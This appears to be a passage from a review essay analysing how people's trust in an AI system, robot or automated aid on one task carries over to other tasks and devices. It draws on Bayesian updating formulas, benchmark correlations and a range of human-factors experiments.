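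This result seems to conflict with the paper's main text, which reports that actual accuracy had no significant effect (0.018, p = 0.46). The text describes a model that replaces final belief with accuracy, but the regression in the appendix includes both. Accuracy in one task affects expectations of the next mainly by changing what people think of the assistant, and holding final belief constant removes that effect. The null result therefore means only that accuracy had no detectable influence beyond its effect on belief. Biswas and colleagues do mention that accuracy predicts people's prior belief about the next task when the model omits final belief.

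The randomised comparison found an effect of 0.9 points per 10 points of accuracy. This is compatible with a slope of around 0.3, because people's beliefs changed much less than the assistant's accuracy did. For someone with a starting weight of eight who updates at half the Bayesian rate, 10 extra points of accuracy over ten rounds raise the final belief by only 2.8 points, and a rise of 0.9 points in the next prior is about a third of that. The ratio would be about 0.2 with a starting weight of two and about 0.5 with a weight of twenty. The comparison is not precise enough to confirm a slope of around 0.3.

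Even with random task order, the study also can't separate the effect of the assistant's accuracy from the effect of the task itself, because the assistant was always poor at grammar and always good with pictures. Someone who has just spent ten rounds hunting for grammar mistakes might expect less of any assistant afterwards. Giving half the participants a good grammar checker and half a bad one would separate the two effects.

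If the effect is real, it probably changed delegation only slightly. Based on the paper's estimate of how belief relates to delegation, a prior 5 points higher would raise the chance of delegating from 50% to between 52% and 53%. Biswas and colleagues did not directly test whether performance in one task changed delegation in the next.

### When carry-over is good reasoning

Biswas and colleagues treat any slope above zero as irrational, because they expect a rational user to judge the AI afresh on each unrelated task. Whether that standard is right depends on how closely the user believes the AI's abilities on different tasks are related.

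Let $A$ and $B$ be an AI's unknown accuracies in two tasks. A user expects them to be $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, with uncertainty (standard deviations) $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, and believes that they have a correlation of $\rho$. If the relation is a straight line, learning the value of $A$ should change the user's estimate of $B$ to:

$$E[B \mid A] = \mu_B + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}\,(A - \mu_A)$$

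Users never learn $A$ exactly. They see some answers and revise their estimate from $\mu_A$ to $\mu_A'$. If those answers are relevant to $B$ only because of what they reveal about $A$, averaging over the remaining uncertainty gives:

$$\mu_B' - \mu_B = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}\,(\mu_A' - \mu_A)$$

When the user is equally uncertain about both tasks, the expected change in $B$ is the change in $A$ multiplied by the believed correlation. Suppose they expect 70% accuracy in both tasks, revise $A$ down to 40% and believe in a correlation of 0.3. Their estimate for $B$ should then be:

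$$70 + 0.3 \times (40 - 70) = 61\%$$

Someone who kept expecting 70% would be ignoring evidence they consider relevant. If they were half as uncertain about $B$ as about $A$, perhaps because they had used the AI for $B$ before, the estimate should fall only to 65.5%.

Zero carry-over is the right standard only if the accuracies are unrelated or the user already knows how good the AI is at the second task. If users lack that knowledge and believe the correlation between the accuracies is 0.3, we would expect a slope of 0.3.

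In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) also suggest that people may generalise by applying Bayes' rule to joint beliefs about different questions. They collected 18,972 examples in which people estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate.

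This doesn't necessarily contradict the carry-over between grammar, travel and pictures, because a single answer should have little effect. With a prior of 70%, a weight of eight and a correlation of 0.3, one mistake should lower the estimate for another task by only 2.3 points, which many people wouldn't bother to report. Participants in the three-task experiment, by contrast, saw ten answers before moving on.

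Carry-over happened to mislead people in that experiment. Each participant did three tasks, and the AI's accuracy was 30% on one, 60% on another and 90% on the third, so high accuracy on one task tended to be followed by lower accuracy on the next. The task after the 90% one was at 30% or 60%, an average of 45%, and the task after the 30% one averaged 75%. The correlation between the AI's accuracy on consecutive tasks was −0.5. Participants had no way of knowing this, so the fact that they were misled is little evidence that they reasoned poorly.

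### How strongly AI abilities go together

Outside such experiments, models that are better at one thing are usually better at others. The research group Epoch AI compared the same models' rankings on different benchmarks, or standard tests, and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a median of 0.81 for the pairs of benchmarks it compared, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier analyses that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

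A slope of 0.3 looks, if anything, too low compared with these figures, but the figures mix old and new models, and a model from 2026 beats one from 2020 at almost everything. *The Price of Intelligence* found a correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of dates inflates its own figures. Most users already know roughly how recent their assistant is, so the relevant correlation for them is the one among models of about the same age.

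That correlation could be much lower. Suppose scores on two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73 with each other and 0.8 with release date. Among models released at the same time, the standard formula for a partial correlation gives:

$$\frac{0.73 - 0.8^2}{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.25$$

The 0.8 is only an assumption, but it shows that a published correlation can be high even when the correlation for the comparison a user needs to make is modest.

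Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, tested more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks. Some abilities that are related in humans were nearly uncorrelated in the models, and the abilities a model had varied with its size. Users who judge an AI as they would a person may therefore infer its accuracy on one task from its accuracy on an unrelated one.

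Researchers also disagree about why models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single component captured about half of the variation in scores. A much smaller and statistically borderline component separated Anthropic's Claude models from the others. At the time, Claude models were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The analysis describes two possible explanations for the correlations, a "deep" one in which a single underlying ability improves everything and a "contingent" one in which developers improve many separate abilities at once because customers want them all.

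For someone judging a current model on common tasks, the cause of the correlation hardly matters, since the correlation is useful evidence either way. The cause matters more for an unusual task that developers have never worked on, because the model's general record would still be a good guide in a deep world but might not be in a contingent one.

### Uneven abilities within one model

A single model can be better at some tasks than others even when correlations between models are high. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested leading models on 85 visual problems, such as counting regions or shapes in an image. Three people solved 96% of them on average. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, solved 11%, and Claude Fable 5 solved under 4%, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding.

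AI accuracy also varies within more practical work. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested AI agents in several languages and found that they scored highest on search, followed by execution, adaptability and ambiguous requests. In languages other than English, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 83% on search and 73% on adaptability. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) describes models that reliably solve one task but fail a very similar one.

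Two abilities can be highly correlated across models even when each model is much better at one than the other. Suppose every model is good at search and bad at ambiguous requests, but the better models are better at both. Performance on one task is informative about other tasks only when it is better or worse than the user expected. A user who knows that AI systems handle ambiguity badly therefore shouldn't think less of their assistant's search skills when it fails on an ambiguous request. In the formula for carry-over, $\mu_A' - \mu_A$ is then close to zero.

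Most users don't know how accurate AI systems normally are on each task. Participants in the three-task experiment expected about the same accuracy on grammar as on pictures, so they would have taken a score of 30% on grammar as a sign that this assistant was poor. Someone who thought that all AI systems were bad at grammar would have had less reason to lower their expectations for the next task. Telling people which tasks AI systems usually do badly might therefore reduce carry-over without asking them to ignore evidence.

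Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes this kind of unevenness mathematically. Tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answers only at randomly scattered points. Between those points it estimates the answers, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. Users can see how good the AI is overall but not where the gaps are.

Gans compares the gaps in an AI's abilities to the spans of a bridge that alternate between two and eight metres. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the span beneath them, averaged over the distance walked, is 6.8 metres. Users likewise run into an AI's weaknesses more often than a simple average of its gaps would suggest. Doubling the number of supports halves every span, but the long ones still cover 80% of the bridge, which is one reason better models can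 still fail unexpectedly.

In the model, an error should also lower a user's expectations for distant tasks, but only if the user doesn't know how densely the AI's knowledge covers the line. Such a user should treat the error as a sign that gaps are wider everywhere, and lower their expectations for every task. A user who already knows the density learns nothing about a distant task from an error in one gap, because the gaps are independent of each other.

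### Do people assume too much correlation?

The strongest evidence that people generalise too far comes from comparing how they judge AI with how they judge other people. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 participants answered 16 sets of trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. Two thirds of participants then saw the real scores. The researchers matched the AI's accuracy on each topic to that of real people, so the AI and human partners had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses.

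Participants recognised that both human and AI partners were better at some topics than others. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated across topics than a person's, even after seeing its scores. After the first round, people with a weak AI partner lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where their initial estimates were already too low. By the end, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average.

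The AI partner was unusual, which may partly explain this apparent mistake. To match the human scores, Kelly and colleagues used different language models for different topics, so the same "AI system" could be one model for cities and another for maths. If real systems that do well on one topic tend to do well on others, participants may have started with a sensible assumption that didn't fit this partner. They still gave too little weight to the scores they saw, as people did in the three-task experiment.

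A more capable AI can be less useful if users misjudge how its success on one task relates to its success on another. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model's successes may persuade a user that it can do all maths, including the single-variable problems it always gets wrong. A user who correctly sees that the first model can do only arithmetic will get fewer wrong answers from it than from the second.

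### What the independence axiom requires

The question of rationality also depends on what sort of rule people break when they violate choice independence. Erlei and colleagues base that condition on the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. For any gambles $L$, $M$ and $N$, and any probability $p$ above zero, the axiom requires:

$$L \succsim M \iff pL + (1-p)N \succsim pM + (1-p)N$$

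The symbol $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as", and the mixture $pL + (1-p)N$ gives the person gamble $L$ with probability $p$ and gamble $N$ otherwise. Suppose someone would rather be paid for the AI's forecast than for their own. Now suppose they are paid for the forecast they choose only if a coin lands heads, and get £1 if it lands tails. They should still prefer the AI's forecast, because their choice makes no difference when the coin lands tails.

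In the crop experiment, participants forecast both crops, so the other crop doesn't replace the forecast in this way. Choice independence is therefore closer to what economists call separability, under which preferences about one part of an outcome don't depend on the other parts. People can violate it while obeying the independence axiom, for two reasons.

Risk can make a person's choices in two tasks depend on each other, even if they are maximising expected utility. If both tasks contribute to their total earnings, a cautious person might make a safer choice in one because the other has become riskier.

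The more important reason is learning. The axiom applies to gambles whose odds are fixed. If an AI's mistakes on one crop make someone think it is less accurate on the other, they see different odds of success from relying on it, so they are choosing between different gambles. A perfect Bayesian who obeyed all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms would make the same inference if they thought the tasks were related, a case that Erlei and colleagues exclude.

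Erlei and colleagues also cite the decoy effect as a violation of the axiom. In this effect, adding an option clearly worse than an existing one makes the existing one more attractive. Strictly, the effect violates a different condition, which concerns adding options to a menu and doesn't involve mixtures. Past findings about either condition are therefore a poor guide to how often people will let an AI's errors in one task affect their choices in another.

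The payment rule in the crop experiment creates a true mixture, because a random draw decides which round determines the bonus. Someone who obeys the axiom should therefore treat each round as if it were the only one.

### How much the other task should matter after direct experience

The experimenters have a good argument that carry-over is more than learning. Participants in the crop experiment had already seen 30 rounds for each crop, so even if the AI's accuracy on one crop was informative about the other, it should have added little to what they already knew.

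The updating formula shows how quickly the influence of another task should fade. Suppose an AI's poor performance in task A has lowered someone's estimate of its accuracy in task B from 70% to 61%, and their prior has a weight of eight. The table shows how much of that 9-point difference should remain as they see the AI's answers in task B, and how much would remain if they updated at half the Bayesian rate.

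| Answers seen in task B | Bayesian updating | Half-rate updating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 points | 9.0 points |
| 1 | 8.0 points | 8.5 points |
| 10 | 4.0 points | 6.5 points |
| 30 | 1.9 points | 5.4 points |

Slow updating can turn reasonable carry-over into a mistake. It may be sensible to expect less of an AI at the start of a new task, but this effect should mostly disappear once people have good evidence about that task. Someone who updates at half the Bayesian rate would keep more than half of the original difference in expectations after 30 answers.

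In the crop experiment, the remaining effect should have been even smaller than the table suggests, because participants saw the size of each error, not just whether the answer was right. Under steady noise, the substitute model's error on the easy crop was at most 5 units in all 30 rounds.

Most participants would have done better to delegate the easy crop to the model even if its large errors on the hard crop had occasionally appeared there too. A run of 30 rounds without such an error makes a failure rate above about 10% unlikely. If the model made an extra error of 24 units in one round out of ten, its average error would rise from about 2.5 units to at most 4.9. The average participant's own forecasts missed by about 8 units.

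The reply is much weaker for the three-task experiment, because Biswas and colleagues measured carry-over before participants had seen any of the assistant's answers in the new task, when its record in other tasks was their only evidence about it. A zero slope is a reasonable standard for someone who has watched an AI do a task many times, but not for someone about to use it for that task for the first time.

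## How task similarity and difficulty shape the carry-over

In the formula, reasonable carry-over depends on how closely a user thinks an AI system's abilities in two tasks are related, which probably varies between pairs of tasks. If a chatbot plans a trip badly, a student should doubt its restaurant tips more than its grammar. Difficulty may matter too, since most people would worry more about an assistant that can't add than about one that can't solve a hard equation. Experiments mostly support the effect of similarity, but the results on difficulty are mixed. In one condition of the crop experiment, people relied more on a model for the hard task when it made errors on the easy one.

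### A household robot and a simulated car

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested both ideas with 32 people. In one part, a real robot picked up household objects or moved around a mock studio apartment. In the other, participants sat in a simulated self-driving car in virtual reality while it parked itself or handled junctions, roundabouts and lane merges.

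Participants first sorted the 12 tasks in each part by type and difficulty. They then watched the machine attempt two tasks of the same type and difficulty, and it either succeeded at both or failed at both. The failures were mild, such as missing an object or stopping short of a parking space. Before and after watching, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the machine to do three other tasks, which differed from the demonstrated ones in type, in difficulty or in neither.

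Trust carried over much more between tasks of the same type. After the household demonstrations, people's trust in other tasks of the same type differed from their trust in the task they had watched by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for tasks of the other type. Ratings also changed more for tasks of the same type, with both the robot and the car.

Ratings for the other type of task also changed, though by less, and Soh and colleagues conclude that trust carries over even between dissimilar tasks. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems because they measured the size of each change but not its direction, so random differences between the two ratings would also produce an average above zero. A group that rated twice without watching anything would have shown how much of the change was noise.

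People who saw the machine succeed at a hard task also trusted it with easier ones, while people who saw it succeed at an easy task were more doubtful about harder ones. For the driving tasks, the gap in trust between the demonstrated task and an easier one was 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 for a harder one. For the household tasks, the paper's text gives gaps of 2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones, but these contradict the sentence they appear in. The two numbers are probably swapped, because the figure caption and the driving results both show the opposite pattern. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more to harder tasks than to easier ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

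The result for successes rests on only about 16 people in each part, and it doesn't necessarily show that trust carried over from one task to another. Someone could trust easy tasks more than hard ones from the start and learn nothing about other tasks from the demonstration. After seeing any success, they would trust the demonstrated task highly, so their trust in an easy task would be close to that level and their trust in a hard one far below it. Comparing how much trust in each task rose would have been a better test.

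### Trust as a function over tasks

Earlier mathematical models of trust in machines mostly represented trust as a single number that rises after a success and falls after a failure. Soh and colleagues replaced that number with a function that gives a level of trust for every possible task. They used a Gaussian process, a standard method for learning an unknown function from a few observations.

In this model, each task has a hidden score that represents how well the machine can do it, and a person starts with an uncertain belief about every score. The model places tasks on a map on which similar tasks lie close together. A kernel turns the distance $d$ between two tasks into a number between 0 and 1:

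$$k = e^{-d^2}$$

When a person first sees the machine do task $x$, their estimate for another task $x'$ moves by this fraction of the change for $x$:

$$\text{change for } x' = k(x, x') \times \text{change for } x$$

For example, a task 0.5 units away has a kernel value of 0.78, and a task 1.4 units away has a value of 0.14. The next table shows trust, meaning the expected chance of success, after one demonstration, assuming that trust in every task starts at 50% and that random variation in performance is as large as the person's initial uncertainty about the scores.

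| Task | Kernel value | Trust after a success | Trust after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrated task | 1 | 67% | 33% |
| A near task | 0.78 | 63% | 37% |
| A far task | 0.14 | 52% | 48% |

Most of the change carries over to similar tasks, and almost none to dissimilar ones. When a person is equally uncertain about both tasks, the kernel plays the same role as the believed correlation in the two-task formula. However, the model estimates the kernel from the words that describe the tasks, so it can handle any pair of tasks, including ones that nobody has rated.

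A kernel is symmetric, because the distance from a hard task to an easy one is the same in both directions. To allow for difficulty, Soh and colleagues let trust start lower for some tasks than for others. Suppose trust starts at 80% for an easy task and 30% for a hard one, with a kernel value of 0.78 between them. Under the same assumptions about uncertainty, one demonstration has these effects on the other task:

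| What the person sees | Trust in the other task before | Trust in the other task after |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the hard task | Easy: 80% | 92% |
| Success at the easy task | Hard: 30% | 34% |
| Failure at the easy task | Hard: 30% | 13% |
| Failure at the hard task | Easy: 80% | 75% |

Surprising results have the largest effects. People learn little when an AI succeeds at an easy task, but when it fails at one, their trust in it on the hard task falls by more than half. This strong reaction can be reasonable if they are right about which tasks should be easy for the AI.

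Soh and colleagues tested their models by predicting trust ratings for tasks left out of the training data. For both the robot and the car, the best Gaussian process model had an average error about 16% smaller than that of a model with a single trust number. Adding a small neural network that could depart from Bayes' rule improved the predictions further, which suggests that people's trust does not follow the rule exactly.

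The accuracy of the task map is limited by the task descriptions it is built from. After a simulated person saw the robot steer around obstacles but fail to pick up a lemon, one version of the model reasonably predicted more trust in "Go to the table" (0.86) than in "Pick up a banana" (0.61). But it also predicted trust of 0.83 in "Navigate to the moon", a task the robot could not possibly do.

### Inferences from a language model's answers

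Vafa and colleagues studied task similarity for language models on a much larger scale, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from school subjects and law to logic puzzles. Most random pairs of questions left people's expectations unchanged, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change them, and then showed people more of those pairs.

BERT learned to predict people's inferences fairly well. It ranked a pair of questions that changed expectations above a pair that didn't about 81% of the time. A simpler method, which used only whether the first answer was right and whether both questions came from the same task, did so 69% of the time. People therefore generalise in a regular way that depends on more than a question's subject.

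BERT's predictions also suggest that mistakes carry over more than successes. It predicted an average 46% chance that people would revise their expectations after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. For example, a mistake in chemistry was likely to affect expectations about metabolism, while a correct answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to affect expectations about arithmetic. A right answer to a basic question about colour had little effect on expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer had a larger effect.

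The researchers then tested how well people who generalised in this way would use eight language models. Their score is higher when people have high expectations for questions that a model gets right and low expectations for questions that it gets wrong. The weight given to errors depends on how sure a user must be before relying on a model. At a 99% threshold, one wrong answer counts as much as 99 right ones. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, had the best score at a 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at a 99% threshold (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, because people who see them succeed expect too much of them elsewhere.

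That conclusion needs some qualification, because the score at the 99% threshold depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. By BERT's estimate, people gave GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The estimate for Alpaca, a much weaker model with the best score (0.392), was only one or two percentage points lower. The calculation also divides by the number of questions each model gets wrong, so making fewer mistakes doesn't in itself improve GPT-4's score. GPT-4's errors were slightly harder to foresee than Alpaca's, but a cautious user could still have received fewer wrong answers from GPT-4.

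All eight models are now obsolete, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer ones. Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, which leaves less room for harm, but people may also trust them more. Some later research suggests that the basic problem persists. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than those of generative AI. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes work by Mancoridis and colleagues on "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that would be easy for a person who understood it. For example, a user who sees a chatbot define "metaphor" correctly may wrongly assume that it can recognise one.

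### When a system fails at something easy

Two older experiments on automated aids for spotting targets found that an aid's errors can be especially damaging when they occur on tasks people find easy. In the first, the aid missed targets either on trials that people found easy or on trials they found difficult. People whose aid missed the easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, even though it missed no targets there, and their overall performance suffered as a result. In the second, false alarms on easy trials had much the same effect.

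Carry-over of this kind would do most harm to a complementary system, which makes its mistakes in work the user finds easy.

*Human Learning about AI* offers an explanation called human projection, the assumption that whatever is difficult for humans is also difficult for AI. A good maths student rarely fails an easy question, while a weak student often does, so failing one is strong evidence of weakness. Failing a hard question is much weaker evidence because both students may do so. If people judge AI in the same way, they will treat its mistakes on easy tasks as strong evidence that it is weak.

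The researchers tested this with 414 school maths questions. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of them correctly, and its mistakes were almost unrelated to how many people got a question wrong. Participants still expected it to do worse on questions that people found harder. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a question, their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success fell by about 3 points. A separate group estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person would succeed, and their estimate fell by about 6.5 points.

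Participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance of correctly answering one of the hardest questions, saw how it had done on a different question, and revised their estimate. They lowered it more after a failure on an easy question than after a failure on a hard one. The regression implies a difference of about 5 percentage points between the easy and hard failures used in the experiment, and about 13 points between the easy and hard successes. Because every estimate concerned a hard question, this is fairly direct evidence that mistakes on easy questions lower expectations for harder questions in the same subject.

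Whether people are wrong to judge what is hard for AI by what is hard for them depends on the task. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people and 46 language models answered questions about everyday cause and effect, and the models tended to do worse on the questions that people also did worse on. In maths, however, human difficulty did not predict how well ChatGPT 3.5 performed.

*Human Learning about AI* also reports a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. Current and expecting parents read real conversations in which Dewey had given useless answers. Some answers came from misunderstandings that a person might have, while others were bizarre. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable, whereas advice on baby food is bizarre. The parents' belief in Dewey's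 performance fell 80% further after the bizarre answers than after the understandable ones. When asked to choose between links to Dewey and to parenting articles, 39% of those who saw bizarre answers chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. Few people in either group went on to use it (1.3% and 3.3%).

Mistakes on easy tasks don't always reduce reliance more than mistakes on hard ones. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, the kind of diagram the tool failed on made no significant difference to bids. Bids averaged about 24 cents, and the data make a gap much larger than four cents unlikely.

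Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind strange errors if the pattern is clear. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, either easiest or hardest first, so they could notice that the tool failed only at one end of the range. People readily rely on calculators, which excel at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation, a combination found in no human. To test the idea, the researchers propose comparing the difficulty-based pattern with one that users would struggle to spot, such as errors caused by unusual characters in the labels.

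Experience with AI may also matter. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five failures on simple diagrams led to significantly lower bids than five failures on complex ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. The analysis was exploratory and made dozens of comparisons, but the difference remained significant after correcting for them. If the result holds up, projection could weaken as people learn that AI systems fail on unexpected tasks.

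### How well people keep tasks apart

Several results show that people's opinion of a system varies with the task. Soh and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about their general trust in the machine. The scores correlated at over 0.9 with trust in tasks of the same type and difficulty as the demonstration, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in the other type of task.

People can also learn to use an AI for some questions and not others. In another experiment in *Human Learning about AI*, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether a human or an AI should answer a maths question, and saw whether their choice succeeded. Humans were right on 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both. The researchers' theory predicts that people who expect AI to struggle with the same questions as humans will end up using it for everything or for nothing.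 When the researchers presented the AI as human-like, 34% of participants eventually chose it for everything, but 55% chose the best division, with humans answering the easy questions and the AI the hard ones. When they presented it as a neutral "black box", 73% chose the best division. Expecting AI to struggle where humans do misled some people, but most could learn to divide the work when they had plenty of feedback on both kinds of question.

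People also consider more than accuracy. In *Assistant or Actor?*, the small study of students with an AI agent, students trusted the agent least with an email to a professor, which it sent without showing them first. All 20 objected to this, even though most thought the email was adequate. Checking a final assignment before submission had the highest stakes, but students could still check the agent's choice of file themselves, and they trusted it almost as much with this task as with planning a schedule (3.80 and 3.85 out of 5).

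The researchers suggest that people may carry a general sense of an agent's competence from task to task while deciding separately how much freedom to give it. This would reconcile their results with the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found, but the study can't confirm it because the email task differed from the others in several ways at once. The students also all studied computer science.

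### Do easy errors raise or lower reliance on hard tasks?

The results on easy errors don't all point in the same direction.

| Experiment | Comparison for errors on the easy task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target detection | Errors on hard trials | Less trust and agreement on hard trials |
| *Human Learning about AI*, maths | An error on a hard question | Lower expectations for a hard question |
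| Anthis and colleagues | Errors on complex diagrams | No significant difference in bids for diagrams of all difficulties |
| Erlei and colleagues, steady noise | No avoidable errors | Hard-crop delegation 5 points lower, not significant |
| Erlei and colleagues, rare noise | No avoidable errors | Hard-crop delegation 11 points higher |

The results may conflict partly because participants knew different amounts about the AI's performance on hard tasks. In the maths experiment, they saw one answer to another question and had no record of ChatGPT on hard questions, so they could only infer its ability from the easy mistake. In the crop experiment, they already had a long record of the model's hard-crop forecasts, so they had little to infer from the easy crop, and weaker influences on their choices could show up more easily.

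Direct evidence can explain why delegation of the hard crop didn't fall, but not why it rose under rare noise. The Gaussian process model can't explain the rise either. Its kernel is always positive, so with only two tasks, a failure at one can lower trust in the other but never raise it.

Under rare noise, contrast may have made the complementary model's mostly perfect hard-crop forecasts look even better beside its constant mistakes on the easy crop. Contrast should also have helped the substitute model, whose excellent easy-crop forecasts appeared beside terrible hard-crop ones, but people delegated the easy crop to it less often under both kinds of noise. If contrast had an effect there, something else must have outweighed it.

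People may instead have decided that the complementary model was a specialist. They could have reasoned that a forecaster who gets the hard crop right but the easy one wrong must have a particular skill with the hard crop, while one with the opposite record is mediocre, since anyone might manage the easy crop. This would explain why delegation rose for the complementary model and fell for the substitute. It also fits the ratings, in which users of the complementary model under rare noise had more confidence in its hard-crop forecasts but less trust in it overall. Under steady noise, the model's mistakes on the easy crop came and went, so it may have seemed erratic instead of specialised. This account fits more of the results than contrast does, but it is easy to construct once the results are known, and nobody asked participants what they thought the model was designed to do.

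Changes in self-confidence could also affect delegation, because people compare the model with themselves. Higher self-confidence under rare noise may explain why delegation of the hard crop to the best-possible model was unusually low, and therefore part of the 11-point difference. It is a less plausible explanation for the rest, because users of the complementary model usually forecast the easy crop better than it did, and beating a model should make people more willing to trust themselves. Erlei and colleagues measured self-confidence only at the end and didn't vary it independently of the noise.

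The increase remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, but chance is still hard to rule out because the increase comes from one of four comparisons and no one appears to have replicated it. When an experiment of this size finds a significant effect that nobody expected, the true effect is often smaller than the measured one. The 11 points could reflect a modest true increase combined with a baseline that happened to be unusually low.

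None of these explanations has been tested directly. A new experiment could give everyone the same complementary model and the same noise, and tell a randomly chosen half that the model's developers had designed it for the hard crop. If people normally infer that the model is a specialist, telling them should make little difference, whereas saying the same about a model that is good at both crops should increase delegation of the hard one. To test the contrast explanation, the experiment could show some participants the two crops' records side by side and others the same records on separate days. Asking people about their self-confidence before each decision, instead of at the end, would help show whether it changes first.

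## When one of several systems fails, and what happens to trust in the others

People may apply their opinion of one system to another, as well as their opinion of a system on one task to another task. A driver whose parking sensor keeps beeping at nothing might start to doubt the car's automatic brakes, even if the two share no parts. Research on this began with aircraft and industrial plants, where one operator supervises several automated aids.

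People with component-specific trust judge each aid by its own record, while people with system-wide trust treat the aids as one unit, so a failure in one lowers their trust in all of them. In many experiments people fall between the two, losing most of their trust in the aid that failed and a little in the others. Researchers call this smaller loss the pull-down effect.

### Watching gauges with automated aids

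In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people watch two gauges for faults while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, which participants could follow or ignore. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) report in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that the aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, depending on the condition.

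A poor aid lowered participants' trust in a perfect one. They seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of reliability. If they had judged each aid separately, they would have followed the perfect one equally often whether the other was perfect or poor, which would be choice independence applied to separate devices.

With only two gauges, a single bad aid makes up half the system, so later experiments added more. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four gauges with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time. Participants performed better overall when they received information about the aids and feedback on them, but how often they agreed with each aid still showed a largely system-wide strategy. A heavy workload doesn't fully explain the effect. Rice and colleagues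 describe a four-gauge experiment in which the poor aid still affected trust in the others even though participants had no second task.

The next table shows what would happen if people judged every aid by the group's average reliability, when one aid is right 70% of the time and the others are always right.

| Number of aids | Average reliability | Each perfect aid underrated by | Faulty aid overrated by |
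|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 8 | 96.25% | 3.75 points | 26.25 points |

In a large group, then, averaging would only slightly reduce people's trust in the good aids. The greater danger would be that people trust the bad one too much.

Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, tested a group of eight aids. One was right 70% of the time and the other seven never erred, yet the faulty aid affected how people used the perfect ones. If people had judged every aid by the group's average accuracy, this would have lowered their estimate for each perfect aid by less than four percentage points, which would be hard to detect. People may therefore give a failing aid more weight than its share of the group.

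Tunstall and colleagues also varied the kind of error, with the bad aid raising false alarms for some participants and missing real faults for others. Both kinds affected how participants used the perfect aids, but false alarms had a larger effect on both compliance (acting when an aid raises an alarm) and reliance in the narrow sense (leaving a gauge alone when its aid is silent). This may be because false alarms are easier to notice. An operator who responds to one can see that nothing is wrong, but may never discover a miss without checking a gauge whose aid gave no warning.

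### Imagined failures in planes and cars

Rice and colleagues then tested whether people need any experience of the devices for one failure to affect their trust in the others. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation controlling them had failed. Participants rated their trust in that automation and in the autopilot, wing flaps, landing gear and seat-back screen. In a second study, 120 people imagined a rental car whose low-fuel light came on with the tank almost full, then rated their trust in the light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

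Reading about the failure explained 37% of the differences between people in average trust in the plane study and 33% in the car study. These are large effects, but the averages include the device that failed, so they would have fallen even if people had lost trust only in the oxygen masks. Rice and colleagues report that trust in the other devices also fell, but they did not test that fall separately.

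Some loss of trust in the other devices would be reasonable. Participants knew nothing about the landing gear except that it belonged to a plane with faulty oxygen masks, and the same airline maintains both. Similarly, a rental company that neglects a warning light may also neglect the brakes. The gauge experiments are better evidence that people mistakenly lose trust in working devices, because participants could watch the perfect aids perform.

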